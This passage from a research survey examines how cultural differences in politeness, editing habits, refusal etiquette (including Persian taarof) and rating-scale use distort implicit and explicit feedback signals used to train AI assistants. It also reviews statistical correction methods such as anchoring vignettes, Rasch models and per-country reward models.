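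The individual conversations show why a single rule for repetition can fail. An English-speaking user asked for "10 more" unusual uses for a brick and then "5 more", and reported dissatisfaction with the answer in between. A Polish user asked ChatGPT to calculate how many seats three parties would win. When ChatGPT explained the calculation method, the user repeated the request almost word for word and also reported dissatisfaction.

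A Japanese user asked ChatGPT about a program on ordinary broadcast television. ChatGPT replied that no reruns were planned and listed streaming services. The user answered, "No, that's the one currently airing on terrestrial television." Under Liu and colleagues' scheme, this would probably count as negative feedback with a correction, but the user did not say they were dissatisfied.

Saito and colleagues suggest that Japanese speakers may express dissatisfaction less openly, citing research on how much they disclose about themselves. This doesn't fit the example well, because the user openly corrected ChatGPT. The user may have seen the correction as a normal part of the conversation, or may have been annoyed but not enough to report it. Self-reports also miss dissatisfaction that people consider too minor to report, so they don't directly measure how people feel. And one conversation can't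 show whether other Japanese users would respond the same way.

The study also excluded conversations that ended right after a dissatisfying answer, because there was no next message to analyze. This removed 50 of 157 English conversations (32%) and 7 of 27 Polish ones (26%). If people in some cultures tend to leave rather than complain, a system that uses only follow-up messages will miss much of their dissatisfaction.

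How users phrase a message can also affect the quality of the next answer. *No Universal Courtesy* (Mehta, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI models with prompts of varying politeness. Courteous or direct prompts worked best in English, deferential and indirect ones in Hindi, and assertive ones in Spanish. A blunt user and a polite user who start with the same request may therefore have different reasons to complain later.

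### How an edit becomes a preference

*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* ranks the edited text above the draft. It also uses the edited text as an example for the model to imitate and as a measure of how much work the draft left for the user.

Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, instead describe users' preferences in words. Their method has these steps:

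1. When a user asks for a summary or an email, the system finds similar past requests and the preferences it stored for them, such as "bullet points, brief".
2. A language model merges these into one description, and the assistant writes a draft to fit it.
3. The user edits the draft, and the system counts how many small pieces of text it would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the draft into the edited version.
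4. If this number is above a set tolerance, a language model writes a new description that would explain the edits, and the system stores it.
5. If there is little or no editing, the system stores the description it used for the draft.

The aim is to reduce the total amount of editing:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Delta_{\text{edit}}(y_t,y'_t)$$

Here $y_t$ is the draft for request $t$, $y'_t$ is the user's version, and $\Delta_{\text{edit}}$ is the number of changes between them, so an unedited draft counts as zero. Over 200 requests for each task, the method reduced editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails compared with an assistant that didn't learn.

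In one test by Gao and colleagues, GPT-4 played the user and edited every draft that it judged not to fit its assigned preferences. In another, they told three people which preference to follow and asked them to edit any text that didn't match it. Neither test included the decision real users have to make about whether a fault is worth fixing.

The fifth step makes this a problem for people who rarely edit. Suppose someone dislikes the casual tone of a draft but sends it unedited. The system stores "casual" as a suitable description and writes similar emails casually later. The lack of edits would look like success even though the user keeps getting a tone they dislike.

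Frequent editing can mislead a system too, because people often add facts that the assistant could not have known. *Actionable Feedback* examined 30,000 medical visits in the United States for which an AI product had drafted part of the notes. It estimates that over 45% of the edited notes contained information missing from the model's input. When the researchers trained models on simulated edits that added such information, the models made more unsupported statements. The researchers reduced the problem by removing these additions, along with edits that reflected personal style. For an assistant used worldwide, removing "personal" edits could also remove conventions shared by most users in a country, such as how to address a superior.

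### Whether people in different cultures edit differently

There is little research on how willingness to edit AI drafts varies across cultures, and no published study seems to have tested whether people from more hierarchical cultures are less willing to correct them.

The closest evidence comes from *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024). In the study, 118 people in India and the United States wrote short texts in English about a favorite food, celebrity and holiday, plus an email asking their boss for leave. GPT-4o gave suggestions to 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans as they typed.

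| | India | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions accepted | 25% | 19% |
| Share of the final text that came from AI | 53% | 42% |
| Texts in which the writer changed or deleted an accepted suggestion | 63.5% | 59.4% |

The suggestions often had a Western bias, with pizza as a favorite food and Christmas as a favorite festival, and they made Indian participants' writing more like Americans'. Indians may have accepted more suggestions because they were writing in a second language, because a suggestion was good enough, or because they planned to change it later. A developer who treats acceptance as approval would miss these possibilities and conclude that the suggestions suited Indians better.

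Agarwal and colleagues conclude that Indians had to modify suggestions more often, but the evidence is weak. They resampled their data 100 times for each country and treated the resamples as independent evidence, which makes chance differences look significant. With four texts per person, a direct comparison has a standard error of about six percentage points, larger than the four-point difference they found. Indians also accepted more suggestions, so they had more opportunities to change at least one.

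Ignoring a suggestion is also poor evidence of dislike. Participants accepted 12.3% of suggestions, and 68.8% of the rest disappeared within half a second because the person kept typing. Fast typists may therefore seem to reject suggestions they never read.

Buschek, Zürn and Eiband (2021) looked at language more directly in *The Impact of Multiple Parallel Phrase Suggestions on Email Input and Composition*. They had 156 people write emails with up to six suggestions at a time from GPT-2, an early language model, and found that non-native English speakers benefited more from seeing several suggestions. This supports the idea that writing in a second language partly explains the higher acceptance in India. But someone writing in a second language may accept a phrase because it is useful or because they can't tell that it sounds wrong. To distinguish these reasons, researchers could have Indian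 participants write in both English and their native language, then ask what they thought of the phrases they kept.

### Mouse and eye movements

Mouse and eye movements could provide evidence even when users neither reply nor edit. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded 59 online workers' mouse movements and used their webcams to estimate where they were looking as they read AI answers. A model that used only the text correctly predicted which of two answers a person preferred about 55% of the time. Using mouse and eye movements raised this to 64%. People tended to spend longer on answers they liked and to read more of them.

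Reading behavior also depended on the length and position of the answers. Mouse movements followed the eyes closely only for longer answers, which people had to scroll through. When two answers appeared side by side, people read the left one faster and focused on different parts of each. These patterns might reverse for people who read Arabic or Hebrew, which run from right to left. Reading time could also be misleading for people using a second language, who may linger on an answer because it is hard to understand.

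## What it means when a user accepts a refusal

When an assistant declines a request, both silence and objections in the log are ambiguous evidence of whether the user found the refusal reasonable. Users who don't object may think it was reasonable, but they may also be quiet out of courtesy or deference, or because they have given up.

| Reaction to a refusal | Usual inference | Other possible reasons |
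|---|---|---|
| Thanks | The user is satisfied. | The user is being courteous or closing the conversation. |
| Silence or a new topic | The user accepts the refusal, or gives no verdict. | The user defers to the assistant or sees no point in arguing. |
| Rephrasing | The answer fell short. | The user thinks their own wording caused a misunderstanding. |
| Arguing | The refusal was wrong. | The user is testing the assistant's limits. |
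| Leaving | The assistant failed, or the user was finished. | The user went to another assistant. |
| Low rating | The refusal was wrong. | The user agrees with the refusal but is disappointed. |

Suppose 60% of users in each of two countries agree with an assistant's refusals and raise no objection. Of those who disagree, 10% stay quiet in the first country and 70% in the second. The logged acceptance rates will be 64% and 88%. A developer might conclude that people in the second country want a stricter assistant, although opinion is the same in both.

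A small number of reactions can change what a model learns about refusals. *WildReward* used an AI model to sort users' follow-up messages by satisfaction. In a sample of 10,000 messages, 82% were neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive. The paper left most neutral messages out of the training data, so a user who quietly changed the subject after a refusal usually had no influence, while one who protested did.

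They also had the AI model look for cases where users complained about a refusal it considered justified, and corrected about 572 labels in a dataset of 186,000. Without these corrections, the smaller reward model's accuracy at preferring proper refusals fell from 90.4% to 28.5%, while its accuracy at preferring helpful answers to harmless requests rose from 72.0% to 97.0%. If so few labels can matter this much, a group's habit of protesting refusals or quietly accepting them could also have a large effect. The correction depends on the AI model's view of which refusals are justified, and people in different countries may disagree with it.

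### Leaving, trying again and giving a low rating

Comparing users who were refused with users who got an answer is misleading, because people who make risky requests tend to write fewer messages anyway. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) avoids this problem by using the randomness in AI models' answers. The same model may refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer a nearly identical one in another, so Kireyev could compare how often users wrote again in each case.

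The study had enough data for a precise estimate in 13 pairings of a model with a collection of conversations. In seven of them, a refusal lowered the share of users who wrote again by 3 to 17 percentage points, and in the other six it had no clear effect. For the Koala model, the gap fell from 21 points to 3 after adjustment.

A user who writes again after a refusal has not necessarily accepted it. In one collection of conversations with GPT-3.5, 41% of the messages after a refusal were empty, which made the model generate a new answer. Of the rest, 78% repeated or escalated the request. The effect of refusals also depends on who is asking and what they ask for. With the same version of GPT-4o, the drop from a refusal was 7.6 points in general traffic and 2.9 points in a sample with many risky prompts. All the conversations were in English and the models are now old, so these results can't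 show whether cultures differ.

Claude users also respond to refusals in different ways. Shao and colleagues found that some press the assistant by claiming urgency, appealing to emotion or invoking authority. Others drop the topic without comment when a conversation runs into difficulty. The data don't capture users who leave the chat altogether.

Low ratings of refusals are hard to interpret because people may dislike a refusal even when the alternative is worse. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, 599 participants rated correct answers, false answers and refusals. They recognized that the false answers were less accurate than the correct ones, but were still more satisfied with false answers than with refusals. Participants with a stronger need for definite answers also gave harsher judgments of systems that refused. A low rating may therefore express frustration at having no answer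 rather than a belief that the assistant should have given one.

### Why two preference datasets disagree about refusals

People can appear to favor refusals in one preference dataset and reject them in another. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) analyzed seven preference datasets with sparse autoencoders, which break down the differences between answers into a small number of recognizable features. They estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen, after adjusting for length.

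In HH-RLHF, a dataset Anthropic released in 2022, complying with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing lowered an answer's predicted win rate by 14 percentage points. In data from LMArena, a public website where visitors compare AI answers, refusing lowered the predicted win rate by 31 points, the largest effect in that dataset. Kireyev cites a similar result from Pasch, who found that ethical refusals cut the win rate from 36% to 8% in about 50,000 votes on the same site. PRISM participants also scored refusals lower.

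This contrast is narrower than it first appears. The HH-RLHF feature concerns only violent or illegal requests, and raters in that dataset did not favor evasive answers in general, since it also shows a 14-point penalty for expressing uncertainty or deflecting. LMArena voters also punished correct refusals. When Movva and colleagues examined the clearest examples, the refusals were correct and the competing answers were often unsafe.

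Movva and colleagues describe a preference dataset as the product of three parts:

$$P(\text{prompt}) \times P(\text{answers}\mid\text{prompt}) \times P(\text{choice}\mid\text{prompt, answers})$$

People's reasons for writing prompts could explain some of the contrast. Visitors to LMArena write their own requests, so a refusal denies them something they asked for. A paid rater who writes a harmful prompt as part of a job may not want the answer.

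Users' choices between two answers can't show a preference for or against refusals if neither answer refuses. Movva and colleagues found that PRISM's answers often differed in whether they engaged with the question, while Community Alignment's differed more in content, such as whether they recommended luxury or budget options.

The third part, people's choices, depends on both the raters and their instructions. Anthropic's American raters considered harmlessness as well as helpfulness, so they might mark a refusal as less harmful even if they would rather have read the other answer. Kireyev describes the users of LMSYS, the project that started LMArena, as skewed toward enthusiasts and people testing the models. The two groups' reasons for taking part could explain the difference at least as well as their cultures.

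The prompts, answers, instructions and raters all differ between the two datasets, so nobody can tell from this comparison how much each contributes to the contrast. Researchers could learn more by showing both groups of raters the same pairs of answers and randomly assigning each rater one of the two sets of instructions. Until then, the contrast is not good evidence of a cultural difference.

Movva and colleagues reversed the labels of 1,000 LMArena comparisons in which people had rejected a refusal. This raised a reward model's accuracy on a safety test from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would score 25%, without harming its other abilities. Overruling voters in this way is easy to defend for requests to help with violence, but harder for subjects on which societies disagree, such as jokes about religion.

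### How people refuse one another

Refusing, like promising or apologizing, is a *speech act*, an act people perform by speaking. In a 1990 chapter, Leslie Beebe, Tomoko Takahashi and Robin Uliss-Weltz compared how Japanese and American people refuse. *The Development of Pragmatic Competence by Japanese Learners of English*, by Takahashi and Beebe, summarizes the results. Americans typically began with something positive, such as "I would like to", then expressed regret and gave an excuse. When refusing someone of equal status, Japanese participants usually began with an apology or regret and went straight to an excuse, which was often less specific than the Americans' excuses. Compared with Americans, they apologized more to people of higher status and less to people of lower status.

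Takahashi and Beebe ran a companion study in which 80 people wrote refusals for 12 imagined situations, such as turning down a boss's invitation. The table shows how often the average participant used each element across the 12 situations. The middle column gives the range for four groups of Japanese speakers of English.

| Element | Japanese people writing in Japanese | Japanese people writing in English | Americans writing in English |
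|---|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | 2.1 | 2.3 to 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Avoidance, such as hedging or changing the topic | 4.3 | 0.5 to 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Regret or apology | 4.4 | 2.3 to 4.5 | 3.1 |
| Thanks | 1.8 | 1.5 to 3.0 | 3.0 |

People, especially Americans, often said thank you when they refused, so a thank-you alone doesn't show agreement. Takahashi and Beebe's coding scheme also counts silence, leaving, and vague or unenthusiastic acceptance as possible ways of refusing. They describe a meeting where Japan's prime minister answered a request from President Nixon with a phrase that the interpreter translated as "I'll take care of it." In Japanese politics the phrase was a polite refusal, and Nixon was angry when nothing happened.

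Avoidance was common when Japanese participants wrote in Japanese but rare when they wrote in English. If this carries over to chatbots, researchers who study only English conversations could miss it. But the groups were small, and people may not write on a questionnaire what they would say in conversation. The study also covered how people refuse, not how they respond to a refusal, so it suggests only by analogy that someone who avoids a direct "no" may also avoid telling an assistant that its refusal was wrong.

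Refusals between people also tend to take more than one exchange. In *The pragmatics of refusals in English and Japanese*, Ebsworth and Kodama had eight pairs of Japanese women and eight pairs of American women act out refusals. In both groups, a successful refusal took several turns to negotiate. A system that labels only the user's next message may therefore record the user's first response to a refusal as their final one.

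AI models usually refuse more abruptly. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), Li, Wang and colleagues gave 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and found that 90% of the refusals were explicit. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologized in more than 90% of refusals, but models from early 2026 apologized in at most 4%. A user who expects an apology might agree with the decision to refuse and still give the refusal a low rating. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) supports the general point. It found that the form of a refusal mattered most to how American users perceived it, and that they preferred partial help.

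### Taarof

*Taarof* is a Persian system of ritual politeness in which people often say something other than what they mean, such as offering something they expect the other person to decline, or declining something they intend to accept. *We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl et al., 2025) gives the example of a taxi driver who tells a passenger that the ride is free. The passenger should insist on paying. The table extends this example into a longer, invented exchange.

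| Step | Literal reading | Reading under taarof |
|---|---|---|
| The driver says the ride is free. | The driver doesn't want money. | The driver is being courteous and expects payment. |
| The passenger insists on paying. | The passenger is rejecting a gift. | The passenger recognizes the courtesy. |
| The driver declines the money again. | The driver really doesn't want it. | The driver is continuing the ritual. |
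| The passenger insists again. | The passenger is ignoring the driver's wishes. | The passenger is showing respect. |
| The driver takes the money. | The driver has given in to pressure. | The driver receives the expected fare. |

A system that took the words literally would count two refusals and one reluctant acceptance, and infer that the driver preferred to work for free. A passenger who acted on this inference would leave without paying.

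Ignoring first refusals would not solve the problem, because sincere refusals can be followed by a ritual acceptance. In another of the researchers' scenarios, a guest who is full has declined chocolate a couple of times, but the host keeps insisting. The guest should now accept a piece out of respect, even without intending to eat it.

Gohari Sadr and colleagues wrote 450 scenarios to test whether AI models could respond appropriately. Taarof was the right response in 70% of them and out of place in the rest. They compared five models with three groups of 11 people, each of whom answered 30 of the scenarios.

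| Respondents | Appropriate responses where taarof was expected | Appropriate responses where it was not |
|---|---|---|
| Five AI models | 34–42% | 76–93% |
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |

A classifier rated 84.5% of Llama 3's responses as polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7% followed the norms in scenarios where taarof was expected. DeepSeek V3's score in these scenarios rose from 36.6% with English prompts to 68.6% with Persian ones. Further training raised Llama 3's score on a held-out set from 37.2% to 79.5%. The models date from 2024, so current ones may do much better.

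The benchmark tests whether a model can take part in taarof, not whether it can infer what a user wants. But taarof could also make it hard to infer what a user wants after a refusal. Li and colleagues found that 55% of AI refusals offered a different kind of help. An Iranian user might decline the first such offer out of politeness, and in the log they would appear to want nothing more. Another might repeat the original request because they don't take a first refusal as final, and a system could misclassify this as an attempt to get around its safety rules.

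### Do these habits carry over to machines?

People may not treat an assistant as they would a person. Mehta and colleagues cite an experiment with 1,684 participants in which politeness declined faster in conversations with AI than in conversations between people. Humanlike avatars slowed the decline. The AI model that labeled tone in Claude conversations also classified most users as blunt. But Mehta and colleagues also cite a review supporting the view that people apply social norms to machines that show social cues.

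If users drop courtesy with machines, the thanks they still give may be better evidence of satisfaction. Silence would still be ambiguous, because someone who feels no need to be polite may also see no point in arguing with software. Status matters too. Japanese participants apologized differently to superiors and subordinates, but users could see an assistant as a servant, a colleague or an expert. They are more likely to defer if they see it as an expert, and whether they do may depend on the task as well as the culture.

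No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared how people in different countries react to the same AI refusal. *Let Them Down Easy!* and *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of refusals in mental health support, both used participants in the United States and caution that reactions may differ elsewhere. Direct evidence shows that some users leave, try again or give low ratings after a refusal. The claims that Japanese users hide their disagreement more than Americans do, or that Iranian users bring taarof to a chatbot, are inferred by analogy from conversations between people.

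Researchers could test the analogy by giving people in Japan, Iran and the United States the same refusal, telling half that it came from a person and half that it came from an AI. They could record each participant's reply, then ask privately whether the participant thought the refusal was reasonable. If Japanese participants concealed disagreement from a person but not from an AI, the analogy would fail for them. If they concealed it from both, developers would have a reason to treat quiet acceptance in Japan as weaker evidence of agreement.

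## Methods for correcting differences in how groups use a signal

Most methods for making signals from different people comparable come from survey research, educational testing and machine translation, so the evidence that they work for judgments of AI answers is often indirect.

### Centring and standardizing scores

Centring subtracts a rater's own average from each of their scores. Standardizing also divides the result by the standard deviation of their scores, which measures how widely they spread:

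$$z=\frac{s-\bar{s}_r}{d_r}$$

Here $s$ is the score, and $\bar{s}_r$ and $d_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of rater $r$'s scores. Centring removes the measurement model's intercept, and standardizing also removes its loading.

Centring and standardizing can also remove real differences. If an assistant works well in one user's language and badly in another's, the first user might score three answers 3, 4 and 5, and the second 1, 2 and 3. After centring, both have scores of −1, 0 and 1, as if the second user were merely stricter. Standardizing also gives scores of 1, 3 and 5 the same values as scores of 2, 3 and 4, even if the first person feels twice as strongly.

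*ELQA* (2022) used standardized scores to compare answers to questions about English. It explains that these scores show how well an answer did relative to the others that the same rater saw. A rater who happened to receive bad answers will therefore look strict, and standardizing will raise their scores too much.

Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, tested these adjustments on nearly 140,000 ratings by professional translators. They drew many simulated studies from the data and measured how often a repeated study would preserve every significant difference between translation systems. They only weakly recommend standardizing ratings, because it helped most in studies that ignored their other advice. They strongly recommend having the same rater judge every system's translation of a given text, which cancels out the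 rater's general harshness and any special harshness toward one kind of text.

Standardizing scores can change a ranking without necessarily making it better. In *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025), raw and standardized scores ranked some systems differently, but a human translation that should have come first still came last.

### Asking for comparisons

Asking people to compare items removes the effect of a rater's general tendency to score high or low. In Harzing and colleagues' surveys, rankings gave more believable differences between countries than ratings did. Developers also tend to assume that people agree more when they compare AI answers than when they rate them one at a time.

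In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) tested this assumption with 33 annotators from a graduate computer science course. Each annotator rated AI answers from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, compared the same answers in pairs. Two people judged each of the 720 pairs. The researchers also converted the ratings into preferences by treating the answer with the higher score as the preferred one.

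| Measure of agreement between two annotators | Ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the numerical scores (weighted kappa) | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Agreement on which answer is better (weighted kappa) | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Same verdict, including "no preference" | 54% | 59% |
| Opposite preferences | 14% | 19% |

Comparisons did not clearly reduce disagreement. An annotator's ratings and comparisons led to the same verdict on a pair only 60% of the time, and only about a quarter of the pairs that caused strong disagreement in one format did so in the other. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the formats may measure somewhat different things.

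The annotators all attended the same one-hour training session, so the study can't show how much comparisons help when raters come from countries with different rating habits. Members of each group could disagree with each other as much in comparisons as in ratings, even if only the ratings made one group look less satisfied than the other.

### Anchoring vignettes

Anchoring vignettes are short descriptions of imaginary people that respondents rate on the same scale they use for their own situation. Because everyone rates the same descriptions, differences in those ratings reveal differences in how people use the scale. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) introduced the method to compare survey answers between countries.

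This invented example applies the method to an AI assistant. Two users, Mira and Jonas, answer the question "How well did the assistant serve you?" on a scale from 1 (very badly) to 5 (very well). They then answer the same question about three imaginary users who asked for a train time.

| Case | Mira's rating | Jonas's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Low: the time was wrong and the user missed the train. | 1 | 2 |
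| Middle: the time was right after the user corrected the assistant once. | 2 | 4 |
| High: the first answer gave the right time and the platform. | 4 | 5 |
| Their own experience | 3 | 3 |

Both users give their own experience a 3. Mira places it between the middle and high cases, while Jonas places it between the low and middle ones, so by this measure Mira was better served.

To turn this into a number, the researcher gives a 1 to anyone who rates their own experience below the low case, a 2 to anyone who rates it equal to that case, a 3 to anyone between the low and middle cases, and so on up to 7 for anyone above the high case. Mira gets a 5 and Jonas a 3. With $J$ vignettes, there are $2J+1$ positions. If someone gives two cases the same rating or puts them in an unexpected order, the researcher can only narrow the position to a range.

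#### The two assumptions

The first assumption is *response consistency*, which means people use the scale the same way for themselves as for the people in the vignettes. It would fail if Jonas rated other people's experiences more generously than his own.

The second assumption is *vignette equivalence*, which means that everyone understands the situation in a vignette in the same way, apart from random error. King and colleagues found that this assumption failed for some people when they tested health questions in sub-Saharan Africa. These people thought that anyone who would consider running 20 km must be peculiar or mentally ill, so they judged that person less healthy than someone who could run only 5 km.

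Researchers can partly test vignette equivalence by checking whether each group puts the vignettes in the expected order. This check would detect the problem in the running example, but it would miss a group that sees every vignette as somewhat better than other groups do. King and colleagues therefore also recommend pretests and interviews about how people understood the vignettes.

#### Evidence from surveys

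King and colleagues asked 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. Chinese respondents reported more say, even though Mexicans had recently voted a long-ruling party out of office. Respondents also rated how much say the people in a set of vignettes had. Everyone in the vignettes lacked clean drinking water, but they ranged from someone whose preferred candidate was about to win an election to someone who couldn't vote and suffered in silence. About 40% of Chinese respondents rated their own say below that of the person suffering in silence.

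A statistical model put China 0.67 standard deviations above Mexico without the vignettes and 0.36 below it with them. Chinese respondents had lower standards for what counted as having some or a lot of say.

This result fits what was known about the two countries, but nobody can measure political influence directly. Eyesight can be measured, so it offers a better test. King and colleagues asked people in China and Slovakia how much difficulty they had recognizing someone across a road, and gave half of them an eye test. Without vignettes, the survey answers did not differ significantly between the countries. The corrected answers indicated clearly worse vision among the Chinese respondents, as did the eye test. On that test, the Chinese respondents on average saw at 6 meters what a person with normal vision sees at 10.8 meters, compared with 8.0 meters for the Slovaks.

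Vignettes make a survey longer, but not everyone has to rate them. King and colleagues' statistical model can estimate a group's thresholds from a random subset of its members. Two or three well-chosen vignettes give much of the benefit.

#### A close parallel in machine translation

Researchers at Meta used a similar method to compare translation quality across languages. *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs* (2022) introduced it in studies of up to 14 language pairs, and *No Language Left Behind* (2022) used it in a larger translation project. Besides their normal work, all evaluators scored the same *calibration set*, which paired machine translations into English with correct English versions. The researchers adjusted each evaluator's other scores according to how strictly that evaluator had scored this set.

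The adjustment works if evaluators judge a pair of English sentences as strictly as a translation into their own language, which is a form of response consistency. The evaluators also had a fairly clear criterion, since the scale emphasized preserving meaning.

Calibration is harder for preferences. If everyone rated the same blunt answer, a low rating could mean that the rater is strict or that they dislike bluntness, so using that answer for calibration would remove the difference in taste. Cases like the train times are safer because nearly everyone would rank them in the same order. Even so, people in one country may mind having to correct an assistant more than people in another do.

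### Models with a severity term for each rater

Rasch models estimate the quality of a text and the severity of its raters together. *Rating the Raters* uses this version:

$$\log\frac{P(k)}{P(k-1)}=\theta_n-\delta_i-\alpha_j-\tau_k$$

$P(k)$ is the probability that a rater gives score $k$, and $P(k-1)$ is the probability of the score just below it. The term $\theta_n$ is how much of the measured quality text $n$ has, $\delta_i$ is the difficulty of getting a high score on question $i$, $\alpha_j$ is the severity of rater $j$, and $\tau_k$ is the difficulty of the step up to score $k$. Each extra unit of severity multiplies a rater's odds of choosing the higher of two neighboring scores by 0.37.

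Unlike centring, this accounts for which texts a person rated. A rater who received mostly bad answers won't look severe if other people also gave those answers low scores. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, use a model of this kind to separate the quality of AI outputs from the severity of the raters.

The method needs some texts that both groups rate, or some raters who judge texts from both groups. If Japanese raters judge only Japanese answers and Brazilian raters judge only Portuguese ones, adding one unit to the quality of every Japanese answer and one unit to the severity of every Japanese rater leaves all the predictions unchanged. We then can't tell from the data whether the answers are better or the raters more lenient. Bilingual raters or a shared calibration set could provide the overlap.

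A single severity figure can also be too simple. *Rating the Raters* compared nine AI models with people who had rated a large collection of possible hate speech on ten questions. All nine models gave high hatefulness ratings more readily than the median person did. But a model's severity differed significantly from its usual level in 30 of 90 model-question combinations and in 82 of 126 combinations of model and targeted group. For example, all nine rated comments about Muslims as hateful more readily than usual.

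These raters were AI models and the comments were mostly in English, so the figures don't show how often human severity varies. But if people in one country are strict about jokes on religion and relaxed about swearing, an average severity for the country will be wrong for both topics. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) makes the same criticism of models that give each rater a constant severity, and adds that severity may change during a rating session.

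The model is poorly suited to measuring how much people like an answer, because it gives each answer a single value of $\theta$, shared by all raters. If people in one country really like every answer less, the model will count their low scores as high severity, and the correction will remove a real difference in liking. The model works best for qualities that an answer has regardless of who reads it, such as whether it contains errors.

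### Anchoring behavior to a more trusted signal

Researchers can check responses to some survey questions against outside evidence. *Anchoring Vignettes* (2009), a guide to the vignette method, mentions voting records and medical tests. No such record exists for how much someone liked an answer, so developers have to rely on the most trustworthy signal they have.

Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, did this with notifications on Twitter. They wanted to estimate the probability that a user valued a notification, given everything the user did with it. As their anchor they chose the "See less often" button, and assumed that people never press it on a notification they value. The method has four steps:

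1. The researchers draw a diagram of which actions can influence which others. For example, a user has to open a notification before replying to the tweet.
2. They fix the probability that a user valued a notification after pressing "See less often" at zero.
3. They compare notifications sent at random with notifications chosen by an algorithm, on the assumption that users value the random ones less. This helps to estimate how value affects the actions that lead up to the button.
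4. They use the relationships between the button and other actions to calculate how strongly each action indicates value.

The final model gave a 65% probability that the user valued a notification after a click, 77% after watching a video and 93% after a reply. An earlier version had implied that most actions made this less likely. Its diagram left out the fact that people often clicked on a notification to find out what it was before pressing "See less often". An anchor therefore gives sensible results only if the researchers understand what leads people to use it.

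Milli and colleagues judged the model mainly by whether its inferences looked reasonable. They also fitted a single model to all users, which could cause problems if people in different countries used the anchor differently.

Suppose people in two countries with equal traffic dislike half of their notifications. They press the button on 10% of the notifications they dislike in the first country and 2% in the second, so the combined rate is 6%. This means they press it on 5% of all notifications in the first country and 1% in the second. Dividing these shares by the combined rate gives an estimate that people dislike 83% of notifications in the first country and 17% in the second. A single model for all users would make a similar error about any action that is much more common in one of the countries.

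Fitting a separate model for each country removes this error but creates another. The method needs an assumed share of notifications that people value overall, which Milli and colleagues set at 50%. They note that this choice hardly matters for ranking notifications, since it only rescales the results. But using 50% in every country would assume that people everywhere are equally satisfied, and centring has the same weakness.

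The anchor could also mean different things in different countries. Milli and colleagues decided against using the "favorite" button as the anchor because people also press it to bookmark a tweet or end a conversation. In some countries, people might press "See less often", the anchor they chose instead, to save mobile data or to keep a notification off a shared phone. They recommend studying why users take an action and comparing the results with surveys. A developer would need to do both in each country.

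### Reward models for groups and individuals

A developer can train a separate reward model for each country instead of correcting the signals. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to PRISM ratings from Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. The researchers started with a general reward model. When it disagreed with a country's participants about a pair of answers, they treated that pair as evidence of distinctive cultural preferences.

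They trained each country's model only on these pairs, and gave a pair less weight if the general model strongly preferred the answer the participant had rejected. The table shows how often each approach predicted the choices of participants who were not in the training data.

| Approach | Average of seven countries | Mexico | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| General reward model | 58.6% | 51.6% | 64.1% |
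| Further training on all of the country's pairs | 62.1% | 60.9% | 61.8% |
| Training only on disagreements | 46.9% | 52.9% | 39.6% |
| Disagreements with weights, tuned | 63.4% | 63.4% | 64.2% |

Most of the average gain came from using the country's data at all. The special selection and weighting added 1.3 points.

Disagreement with a general model is weak evidence of a cultural preference, and Oh and colleagues acknowledge that some of it may be annotator error. Selecting disagreements also concentrates the errors. For example, people in a country might want the answer the general model predicts for 95% of pairs and the other answer for 5%. If they choose the wrong answer by mistake 10% of the time, they will disagree with the model on 14% of pairs, and about two-thirds of these disagreements will be mistakes.

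Reducing the weight of large disagreements with the general model protects against errors, but it also treats strong cultural differences as less trustworthy than mild ones. If nearly everyone in a country wanted religious comfort after a loss and the general model rated a secular answer much higher, this method would give their choices little weight.

A country model can also treat a reporting habit as a value. If people endorse courteous answers because of a social norm but would rather receive direct ones, the model will learn to give courteous answers. It will pass a test on the choices of other people from the same country, because those choices reflect the same habit. A separate model for each person avoids treating everyone in a country alike, but it will still learn that person's habit. Written explanations like those in Community Alignment could help reveal the habit.

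### Letting people edit what a system infers

A system could also tell people what it has inferred about them and let them correct it. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) tested this in *From Weights to Words* with 450 people who judged moral dilemmas and 449 who chose between movies.

An AI model first suggested ten dimensions that might explain people's choices in each domain, such as respect for tradition or emotional depth. Each participant then made 20 choices. Some did only this, while others also saw three inferences after each choice. These participants could either confirm or remove each inference, or move it along a five-step scale from "skip" to "love".

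Using the named dimensions instead of the same number of random ones improved predictions of people's other choices by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for movies. The table shows how much further people's corrections improved the predictions.

| Type of correction | Moral dilemmas | Movies |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm or remove | +4.5 points | −0.7 points (not significant) |
| Choose a level | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

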